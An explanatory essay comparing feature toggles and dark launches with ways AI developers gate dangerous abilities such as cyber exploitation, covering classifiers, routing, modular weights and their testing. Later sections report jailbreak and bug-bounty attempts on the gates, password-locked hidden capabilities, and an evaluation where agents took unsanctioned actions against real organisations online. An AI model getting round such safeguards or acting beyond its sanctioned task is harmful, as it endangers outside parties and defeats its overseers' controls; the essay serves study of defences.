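# Feature toggles and dark launches for dangerous AI capabilities

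## How software is deployed without being released

A feature toggle, or feature flag, is a setting that determines whether a piece of code runs, and for which users. Companies that operate large websites use toggles to install new code on their servers well before anyone can use it. They then switch it on for a few people, watch what happens, extend it to more, and switch it off if something breaks. According to *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019), the photo site Flickr was the first to use toggles for continuous delivery (keeping software ready to go live at any moment), in 2009. The practice has since spread widely. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) reports 155 active toggles in Kubernetes, a program for running other programs across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a platform for software developers.

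AI companies have begun to handle some dangerous abilities in a similar way. A model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software runs on the company's machines, but only certain customers can use that ability. Anthropic, for instance, sells one model under two names with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. How similar this is to ordinary software depends on what a toggle does.

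### A toggle in a few lines

The consultancy Thoughtworks urged engineers to distinguish deployment from release in *Decoupling deployment from release* (2016). Deployment is a change to an application's components or infrastructure, while release is the point at which a changed feature reaches users and affects the business. Without toggles, the two happen together because everyone gets the new feature when the company installs the new version.

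Separating deployment from release solves a common problem. *Feature Flag* (2010) describes a team that puts out a new version every two weeks but needs three months to build one feature. The team could keep the unfinished work in a separate copy of the code and merge it at the end, but that is often painful. With a toggle, the team can add the feature to the shared code as they build it, deploy it with everything else, and keep it turned off.

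Suppose a shop wants to replace the search function on its website. In simplified form, the code might look like this:

```
# The stored setting, kept outside the program
new_search:
    on:       yes
    country:  New Zealand
    percent:  1

# The rule that decides
function allowed(setting, user):
    if setting.on is no:                     return no
    if user is an employee:                  return yes
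    if user.country is not setting.country:  return no
    return (user.id mod 100) < setting.percent

# The test in the code
if allowed(new_search, user):
    show new_results(query)
else:
    show old_results(query)
```

In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the consultant Pete Hodgson (2017) calls the test a toggle point, the rule a toggle router and the stored setting the toggle configuration. Both versions of the search are always on the server. Employees get the new one and a customer in France gets the old one. A customer in New Zealand gets the new one if her account number ends in 00, because "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100, which is the last two digits. If someone edits the percentage to 10, customers in New Zealand with account numbers ending in 00 to 09 get the new search, including those who already had it. Setting "on" to "no" turns off the new search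 for everybody, including staff. Neither change involves rewriting or reinstalling the program.

*Feature Flag* advises against putting the test around the whole of a new feature. If a link on the home page is the only way in, the team should hide just that link. Hodgson notes that with some toggles of this sort, most of the unreleased feature may sit at a public web address that users have no way to discover. He also describes toggles that testers can override for a single request with a special cookie, and warns that curious or malicious outsiders may do the same. This hardly matters for a half-finished customer survey, but hiding a link is weak protection for a capability whose misuse could hurt people.

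### Hodgson's four kinds

Engineers use the same few lines of code for different purposes, and Hodgson sorts toggles by how long they remain in the codebase and how often the on-or-off decision changes.

| Kind | Purpose | Lifetime | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Keeps unfinished or unannounced features from users | A week or two, sometimes longer when a product manager is holding a feature back | Developers, often by deploying a new version; product managers for launch timing |
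| Experiment | Gives groups of users different versions and compares the results | Hours or weeks, until the statistics are good enough | Product staff set it up, then leave it alone while the experiment runs |
| Ops | Lets operators shut off or trim a feature that strains the system | Usually short, though a few kill switches stay almost indefinitely | Operators of the live system, at once and without a new version |
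| Permissioning | Gives certain users extra features, such as paying customers or beta testers | Up to several years | The answer depends on the user behind each request, so a new subscription can change it |

A toggle can change from one kind to another over time. Hodgson gives the example of a panel of recommended products on a shop's site. Developers hide the panel while they build it, product staff then test whether it raises revenue, and operators finally keep the toggle so that they can turn the panel off under heavy load. The code that checks the toggle can stay the same even though responsibility for the toggle changes twice.

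Some companies write down how long each type of flag should last. GitLab allows two months for a flag that reduces the risk of a deployment, four for one that hides unfinished work and six for a beta feature. Its ops flags have no time limit, but someone must confirm every twelve months that each is still necessary. New flags start off, and each needs an owner. In practice, flags often stay longer than advised. Tërnava found a median lifespan of 185 days at GitLab and 734 in Kubernetes. Forgotten flags have caused expensive accidents. A restriction that admits only vetted users to an AI capability is closest to a permissioning toggle, which engineers expect to keep for years.

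### Widening access and cutting it off

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Gatekeeper, a full-scale version of the shop's rule. Gatekeeper first checks conditions on the user, such as country, type of phone, number of friends or whether the user works for Facebook. It then admits a set percentage of the users who meet them. A typical feature goes first to the engineers who are building it, then to 1, 10 and 100 percent of employees, then perhaps to 5 percent of users in one region, and finally to 1, 10 and 100 percent of users worldwide. Gatekeeper made billions of these checks a second and used a significant share of the processing power of Facebook's front-end servers. The company considered this justified because Gatekeeper let it change products so quickly.

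A canary release gives a change to a small share of users first. *Canary Release* (2014) traces the name to the caged birds that miners carried underground, because toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice to include evaluating the change. In Hodgson's example, a team gives a new algorithm to a random 1 percent of users and compares their activity and spending with those of the other 99 percent. Facebook automated the comparison for changes to its settings. A new setting might go to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands, and it fails if, for example, users' click rate falls too far below the rate on servers with the old setting.

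Hodgson uses "canary" only when a feature is turned on for a random group of users. When the company chooses the group, such as its own staff, he calls it a "Champagne Brunch". The distinction is useful because a random 1 percent of users behaves much like everyone else, so problems in that group suggest that a wider release would have them too. Employees or vetted partners may never do what a hostile member of the public would try in the first hour.

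A kill switch is a toggle that lets operators turn a function off quickly. Hodgson worked with an online retailer that could use kill switches to turn off non-critical features on its purchasing pages just before a high-demand product launch. How quickly a switch works depends on where its setting is stored. If it is in the program's own code, somebody has to deploy a new version. At Facebook, a changed setting spent about ten minutes in automatic canary tests and then took roughly 15 seconds to get from the engineer to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. Facebook also has an emergency stop button for deployments. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* explains that new code goes to employees, then to 2 percent of the live servers, then to all of them, and that the stop button keeps a faulty version from going further.

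### The dark launch of Facebook Chat

A dark launch runs a new function on the live system without showing users anything, whereas a canary release gives the function to a few users, who know they have it. The standard example of a dark launch is Facebook Chat, which Facebook engineer Eugene Letuchy described in a company post (Facebook, 2008).

Chat would go from no users to 70 million practically overnight. Sending messages was the lighter part of the work. The heavy part was keeping everyone informed of which friends were online. In the simplest design, each time a person arrives or leaves, the system notifies every one of that person's friends, so the number of notices per second grows with

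average number of friends × users online at the peak × how often each comes or goes.

Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that 3 million people are online, each has 200 friends, and each arrives or leaves once every ten minutes. The simple design would then send a million notices a second, not counting messages. Facebook's engineers judged that design untenable and built another, and they wanted to see how it performed before the public depended on it.

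Facebook's engineers tested Chat on the real site before releasing it. Letuchy (2009), in *Erlang at Facebook*, dates the start of this dark launch to February 2008. Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, asked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. The servers handled the load, and the engineers fixed the bugs that the test exposed. On April 6 someone sent the first real message ("msn chat?") and a gradual release began, reaching every user by April 23.

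The rehearsal could measure load but not what people would do with Chat, because nobody was using it. *Dark Launching* (2020) makes a similar distinction. It says the technique suits work that a system can do alongside something users are already doing, such as computing recommendations at the checkout without displaying them, and it recommends a canary release for anything that depends on a user's choice. Chat depends on users choosing to send messages, so the engineers had to fake them, and the 17 days of gradual release then showed how people used it. The same article notes that people now also say "dark launch" when they mean a canary release or some other partial release, so a company's announcement that it has "dark launched" something doesn't establish whether any outsider could use it.

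Chat also shows that a function can be doing work while it appears off to users. Facebook had it deployed and running for about two months without releasing it.

### Code that is present and code that is absent

The flags described so far are run-time flags. The program checks the setting while it runs, and both branches of the code are on the machine, so anyone who can change the setting, perhaps remotely, can activate the hidden branch.

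A build-time flag takes effect earlier, when engineers turn the source code into the program they will ship. Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programs, supports such flags. A developer writes a test much like the one in the shop's code. When Bun packages the program, it replaces the test with "true" or "false" and deletes the branch that can no longer run. If the shop built its website this way with the new search off, the servers would hold only the old search, so nobody could turn on the new one by editing a setting, stealing a password or altering a cookie.

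*Feature Flag* calls this a "small advantage", which is true for a half-built survey, but when the hidden function is dangerous, it may be the most important property a switch can have. However, switching the function on or off requires building and deploying the program again. The shop could still widen access in stages by running two builds on different servers and sending some customers to each, but it could no longer make the change in 15 seconds.

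*Canary Release* points out that staged release is harder for software on users' own computers and phones, where the company has less control over upgrades. Some AI developers have even less control because they publish their models for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that nobody can recall such a model afterwards and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A switch on the developer's server has no effect on downloaded copies.

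### What a company can switch in an AI system

A build-time flag needs code that an engineer can point to, and an AI model's abilities are not written in code of that kind. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Training adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections, and these strengths are the model's weights. To serve customers, a company surrounds the weights with more ordinary software, which gives it several places for a switch:

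- The weights themselves. A company can load one set or another. Within a set, no marked block holds the skill at breaking into computers, so there is nothing for an "if" to guard.
- The system prompt, a text that the company puts ahead of every conversation. A sentence telling the model to decline a subject is a switch of a sort, and about the cheapest there is.
- Tools, meaning programs that the model can call, such as a web browser or laboratory software. These are ordinary code, and an ordinary toggle can control them. Removing a tool leaves whatever the model knows in place.
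- Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they flag. A company can run them for some customers and not for others.
- Routing, the choice of which model answers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, for example, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

Apart from replacing the weights, every one of these leaves the ability on the machine, as a run-time flag does.

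When an online shop puts a new search feature behind a switch, its engineers know which code the switch controls, and if the search is bad they will see it in the sales figures within hours. A dangerous capability in a model has no such clear boundary, and its misuse may cause harm far from the company's servers and long after the request. Gradual release may still be worth using for such capabilities, but its record with search boxes and chat windows is not evidence that it is enough.

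A capability may also escape review while it is switched off. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. Dormant code makes no visible change, and by the time somebody switches it on, it is no longer new. Reviewers who followed the definition to the letter could therefore miss the capability both times. Something similar has happened on a small scale. According to a planning note in GitLab's *Improve internal usage of Feature Flags*, the company had not prioritized fixing a security hole in one feature because the feature was behind a flag that was off by default. Customers could already use the feature, presumably because administrators who run GitLab on their own servers can switch flags on themselves.

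## Choosing where in an AI system to put the switch

An AI company can withhold an ability at several levels, from the product customers see down to the text the model learned from. A switch near the surface usually works fast but leaves the ability in the model. A deeper switch leaves less of it there, but the company may have to retrain the model to reverse the change.

| Where the switch is | What "off" means | What remains | Who can turn it on, and how fast | How finely it can aim | What honest users lose |
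|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or tool | The server doesn't run the code for that feature | Everything the model can do without it | Staff who control the toggle, in seconds | One product or tool, for any set of accounts | Every harmless use of that feature |
| System prompt | A text tells the model to decline | The whole ability | Whoever writes the prompt, from the next conversation | Anything that words can describe | Little, apart from some needless refusals |
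| Trained refusal | Extra training has made a refusal the likely answer | The whole ability | The developer, with more training or a second set of weights | By type of request, but alike for all users | Answers to innocent questions that resemble bad ones |
| Classifier that blocks | Another system stops the request or the answer | The whole ability | The developer, by clearing an account, almost at once | By topic and by account | Work in and around the blocked topic |
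| Routing to another model | A weaker model answers | The whole ability in the stronger model, and whatever the weaker one can do | The developer, by clearing an account, almost at once | As finely as the classifier that triggers it | The difference between the two models |
| Removable module or adapter | The server skips, or doesn't have, the weights that hold the ability | Traces in the weights that all subjects share | The developer, with a setting; if a copy lacks the module, only someone who retrains it | One subject per module | Some knowledge of neighboring subjects |
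| Filtered training data | The model never read the material | What it can work out from related subjects | Nobody, without new training | By document, if the labels are good | Harmless documents that the filter removed; vetted users lose the ability too |

### Products, tools and prompts

A company can limit access to an ability by offering it only through a product with a narrow purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, gives an example. Only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but every customer on the Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. These customers get some of the benefit of the ability but can't freely direct it. This protection depends on the product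 blocking other instructions, since a user who got them through to the model could use the ability directly.

Disabling a tool works when the dangerous capability depends on that tool. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a drug-design study in which Mythos 5, equipped with protein-design and bioinformatics software, matched or beat skilled human operators. Nine of the 14 target proteins yielded strong candidates. Without the software, the model could presumably have done much less. In another test, models of the same class did better than AI systems built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. A tool toggle would have made no difference in that test, because the models used only their own reasoning.

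The system prompt is useful for repairing a fault that turns up late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with them by changing the prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, while it worked on a training fix for later models. However, a prompt protects only the product that uses it, and other firms that build on the same model write their own.

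### Refusals that the model has learned

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. This changes the weights, so the refusal behavior is part of every copy of the model, but it doesn't remove the knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) groups refusal training with output filters as methods that restrict what a model produces but leave the capability intact. Anthropic ran some of its dangerous-capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 without the harmlessness safeguards.

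Trained refusal is a poor way to serve vetted users because the model can't check who is asking. If it helps people who say they are authorized, anyone can get help by saying so. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. Some researchers have tried to solve this with a password, training the model to show an ability only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts and points out their common weakness, which is that someone who can retrain the model can bring out the locked behavior without knowing the phrase.

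Refusal training therefore suits requests that the model should refuse from every customer. To give an ability to only some customers, a company needs a control that checks which account sent each request.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 work

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organizations that defend important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. In that time it improved its safeguards without removing the capability. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

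Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. For cybersecurity, the gate on Fable 5 has two stages. A probe, which is a detector that reads the numbers passing through the model as it processes text, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. In simplified form:

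```
function respond(conversation, customer):
    signal = probe(main model's internal activity)
    if signal is low:                     return main model's answer

    topic = classifier(conversation, signal)
    if topic is allowed:                  return main model's answer
    if customer is cleared for topic:     return main model's answer

    if customer is using an Anthropic app:
        tell the customer
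        return Opus 4.8's answer
    return "blocked", topic
```

The line about clearance is an assumption, since Anthropic may instead leave the classifier out for cleared accounts. Otherwise this is much like the shop's rule for its new search, except that the shop's program can look up the country and account number it uses to decide, while this one has to classify conversations by topic and can be wrong. The probe also works only once the main model has started processing a request, so Fable 5 processes even the requests it will not be allowed to answer, much as Facebook's chat servers ran before users could see chat.

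At launch the classifiers covered three areas:

- Cybersecurity, including the writing of exploits and other steps in an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to the next.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8.
- Distillation, meaning the use of a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

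The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier language models, which covers work such as building the systems that train them.

After a block, the response depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. Developers who call the model from their own programs get a refusal and a reason by default, but they can choose automatic fallback.

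Anthropic can lift the safeguards separately. Glasswing partners got the model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and the company planned a program for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic can thus serve several kinds of customer with one set of weights, and add another kind by setting new permissions. It kept this design for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos were still one underlying model in November, and organizations could apply for Mythos through separate programs for life sciences and cybersecurity.

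With fallback, switching a capability off still leaves users with the weaker model's ability, which is well above zero. ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, divides an attack into 16 steps. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. The scores were much closer on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent. The gate therefore withholds a large advantage in writing exploits but only a small one in reproducing known vulnerabilities. Anyone evaluating such a gate has to examine the fallback model as carefully as the gated one.

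### Who pays for the false alarms

The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions on average. Most users would hardly have noticed them, but a biologist would have gotten the fallback on most questions about her work.

Most of the people affected were probably honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers catch every one. If 5 percent of sessions trigger a fallback, a million sessions would produce 50,000 fallbacks, and only 100 of those would be in malicious sessions. The other 99.8 percent would affect people who meant no harm.

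Part of this is deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A new classifier in June flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company later relaxed its biology safeguards and by August had cut blocks there by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

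Even so, a classifier is more selective than many alternatives. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, distinguishes controls on a model's general functions from controls on its cyber abilities. General controls are more readily available, but they are cruder and can make the model less useful for other tasks.

### An ability has no "if" around it

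The comparison with feature toggles is weakest at the level of the weights, because an ability there has no separate code that a flag could switch off. The developer may not even know in advance that the model will have a given ability.

Anthropic found through testing that its models could predict the assembly of viral shells, though it had not explicitly trained them to do so. No engineer could have put a flag around that skill during development, because none had set out to create it.

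A dangerous ability also uses much of the same model structure as harmless ones. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, encountered this overlap while trying to move hazardous knowledge out of existing models. They identified the parts of the model that mattered more for processing hazardous text than ordinary text. They write that setting those parts to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability, so they only weakened them.

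A classifier avoids this problem by separating requests instead of weights, but it raises false alarms when harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic had to send most biology requests to an older model because it could not cleanly separate gene therapy from weapons research.

This is a strong objection to treating today's models as if they contained ordinary feature flags. It doesn't prove that an ability can never be kept in its own part of a model. Engineers don't normally try to keep subjects separate when they train models, but several research groups have now tried.

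### Leaving a subject out

The simplest way to withhold a capability is to remove its subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Roland and colleagues consider training a separate model for each group of users the gold standard of access control, but this is very expensive because five combinations of abilities need five training runs.

Sorting the data is difficult too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. The filter removed more than 8 percent of the training data. More than half of what it removed, at least 4 percent of all the data, was harmless. A looser filter would have kept more of this harmless text, but also more hazardous text.

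### Giving an ability its own place

Shilov and colleagues instead let the model read everything and control where it stores what it learns. Training works by calculating, for each weight, a small correction called a gradient. An earlier method, gradient routing, steers the corrections from chosen texts toward a chosen part of the network. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves some components in every layer for the unwanted subject and follows three rules:

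- On text labeled as belonging to the subject, only the reserved weights change. The corrections to all other weights become zero.
- On text labeled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- On text with no clear label, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The third rule matters because some text on the subject always goes unlabeled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, this unlabeled text also changes mostly those weights.

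The researchers tested this by trying to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. After the removal, the model was worse at biology than models with the same level of general knowledge that were trained on filtered data, even when the filter also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. General learning slowed by 6 percent, and relearning biology took seven times as much text as it did after a standard method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

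Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, comes closer to a real toggle. Each layer has a core that is always on and a small extra module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

core + a × virology + b × cybersecurity + c × nuclear physics + d × Lisp code,

where a, b, c and d are each 1 or 0. (Lisp is a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.) These are run-time flags inside the network, and four of them allow 16 combinations from one training run. During training, text on virology always changes the virology module. In the main experiment it also changed the core half of the time, which makes the model better at virology but the separation less clean.

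The researchers scored each model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same level. A perfect switch would give a score of at least 1 for a subject that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a trial with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the extra topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. In one case, a topic that was switched off still scored 0.61, and filtering did no better, at 0.65. Small models get much of their skill on any topic from general language ability, which no switch removes. In tests of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between on and off scores widened as the models grew.

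GRAM did best where labels were missing. With only half of the training text labeled, subjects meant to be off scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. Adapters matched GRAM when every text had a label, but generally got worse when the researchers turned on several at once.

Both methods require the developer to plan the switch before training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on models that already exist. It uses a common design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. One of the three models they used, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 such experts in each of its 40 layers. The procedure has four steps:

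1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most in comparison with ordinary text.
2. Copy them to make eight new experts, and weaken the originals.
3. Train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text has to do without them. Penalties teach the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
4. Cut the new experts out, and use a light round of unlearning on what is left.

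Removing the new experts cut the Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8 percent to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 80.1 to 77.2 percent. Further ordinary training raised the biology score only to 42.8 percent. To check that the knowledge had moved, the researchers removed an equal number of original experts at random from one of the other models, and its biology score hardly changed.

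The subjects still overlapped, however. Biology and health made up 15 percent of the questions in the broad test but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the total decline from the original models. In the third model, Gemma 4, removing the cybersecurity experts lowered the scores on hazardous cyber questions and school mathematics by 9.5 points each, although later training reduced the mathematics loss to 2.2 points. Honest users can therefore lose abilities that nobody would have listed as part of the restricted subject.

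These results answer part of the modularity objection. Developers can store a body of knowledge in its own part of a model, at least in small models and in mixture-of-experts models of moderate size. But the tests measured how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions. Fable 5's cyber classifiers restrict the ability to carry out a long attack, which is probably much harder to separate because it depends on planning and ordinary programming skill. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. They also don't know how well their modules would withstand the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

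### Keys and dials inside the weights

A removable module is awkward for a company that publishes its weights, because the company has to leave the module out and distribute it separately to vetted users. El Feghali and colleagues put both versions of the model in the same file. The file works as an ordinary public model until a user applies a key, which is a list of swaps between components of different layers. The swaps affect about 5 percent of the parameters and make the model more capable by reordering its numbers without changing their values.

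The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, since reordering a finished model would wreck it. This can add as little as 5 percent to the cost of the main training. A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed form while the public form showed no improvement, and a smaller one recalled 400 invented facts with the key and none without it. The researchers chose these harmless tasks because models of that size are too weak for a direct test of dangerous abilities. Unlike with an ordinary toggle, the developer can't switch the ability off again once a user has both the file and the key.

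In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) use adjustable controls for models that stay on the company's servers. They put controls at 84 places in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each control has ten levels, and a lower level lets the model use less of its computation at that place. The company then searches for a combination of settings that suits each user. They distinguish a gate in this strict sense, which removes an ability from what the model can compute for that user, from a filter, which holds back the output of a model that still has the ability. By that definition, the classifiers on Fable 5 are filters.

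So far the dials don't work well. The researchers chose the settings using half of their test questions and checked them on the rest. On those remaining questions, the suppression of hazardous knowledge shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. When a user is under two restrictions at once, the lower of the two levels applies at each place. In tests, the restrictions roughly added up, but two settings that each did no harm alone could together damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

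Anthropic's classifiers don't have this problem. A user who triggers neither the cyber classifier nor the biology classifier gets the full model, no matter how many classifiers are running. If a company moved those switches into the weights, it would have to test every combination it meant to offer.

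## Testing whether a switched-off capability is really off

An engineer can test the shop's search toggle by setting it to "no", opening the website as a customer and checking that the old results appear. She can also read the code to confirm that nothing else leads to the new search. Aviation rules call for similar evidence that deactivated code in an aircraft can't run by accident. One such check proves little about an ability inside an AI model, because countless requests can draw on the same ability and nobody can read the weights to see which will succeed.

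*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across a representative set of requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one that includes a French dictionary in a test of French vocabulary, doesn't count. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. Testers who get nothing out of a gated model have shown that it didn't exhibit the capability for them, but someone else may still find a prompt that works.

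Testers can reduce uncertainty about whether a capability is really off by measuring it with the toggle on and off, and by paying people to try to bypass the toggle. They have to repeat these tests whenever the system changes.

### Measuring with the gate open

A score of zero behind a closed gate doesn't show that the gate works if the model would have scored zero anyway. Anthropic therefore ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In one, the model received a set of known crashes in Firefox 147 and had to turn one into a working exploit. It succeeded in 88.4 percent of 250 trials. Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's gate closes, succeeded in 8.8 percent. The difference of about 80 percentage points is roughly how much capability the gate has to block on this task.

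The tasks for attacking the gate need to be chosen with the same care. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure could be attributed to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

Even with the gate open, a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On ExploitBench, a 16-step test of browser attacks, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps without prompting and 10.75 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early. Anthropic reports that the same prompt raised Mythos 5.1's score from 11.80 to 12.61. More substantial help, such as better tools or a longer time limit, could raise scores further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5 carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, and it expected better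 results with a larger token budget.

Testing with the gate open is also dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers disabled. Testers need to contain the model in some other way before they remove a gate.

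### Measuring with the gate closed

Testers need to know what "off" covers before they can test it. After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which professionals also do with permission. They block much of the "low-risk dual use" group as a precaution, and should allow benign work. Anthropic wants to withhold only those vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find, so the classifiers have not necessarily failed if Fable 5 points out a flaw in some code.

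For the closed test, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, because with fallback on, the test would have measured Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber evaluations in this mode. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Testers of such safeguards should check what the model produced before it was blocked, as well as whether it was blocked.

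These runs didn't include any attempt to evade the safeguards. They are good evidence that the gate detects an undisguised attack, which it must do to be useful, but a real attacker would also try to evade it.

### Ten switches and 1,024 configurations

The switch that turns off a dangerous capability is one setting among many, and nobody tests every combination. Each independent on-off switch doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten switches give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

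Hodgson says that in ordinary software most toggles don't affect each other, so a team can focus its testing on a few configurations. He recommends testing the current live settings, the same settings with the toggles about to be released turned on, and the settings the team would return to if the release failed. He also suggests testing with every toggle on to catch surprises early.

Engineers who worry about interactions can test every pair of switches. Ten switches make 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible states (both on, both off, or either one on alone), for 180 cases in all. Six configurations are enough to cover every one of them. With the switches labeled A to J:

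```
Test 1:  all ten on
Test 2:  A B C D on, the rest off
Test 3:  A E F G on, the rest off
Test 4:  B E H I on, the rest off
Test 5:  C F H J on, the rest off
Test 6:  D G I J on, the rest off
```

These tests would catch a fault that appears whenever C is on and E is off (tests 2 and 5), but they could miss one that needs three particular settings at once. That risk is usually acceptable for an ordinary website, because customers will encounter a rare combination only occasionally. But an attacker who finds a bad combination will use it every time, so every configuration that outsiders can reach should have its own test.

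Fable 5's four classifiers alone allow 16 combinations of on and off. Most of Anthropic's published tests cover the two extremes, Mythos 5 with safeguards off and Fable 5 with them on. The planned program for biomedical researchers falls in between, and testers have to establish whether someone cleared for biology can use that clearance to get help with a cyberattack.

Settings that people don't usually think of as switches, such as the system prompt, also matter. In a test of harmful requests on many subjects, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94 percent of the time without a system prompt and 98.51 percent of the time with the one from claude.ai, which roughly halved the failure rate.

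### Paying people to attack the gate

A technique that gets past a model's safeguards is often called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work for a single task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all of the tasks the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports several attempts to find either kind before launch.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
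|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5 percent of a set of short tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or some 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two that worked for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
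| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days to adapt earlier work, and about five more on another technique | One exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks; no universal bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; later, some tasks with several steps |

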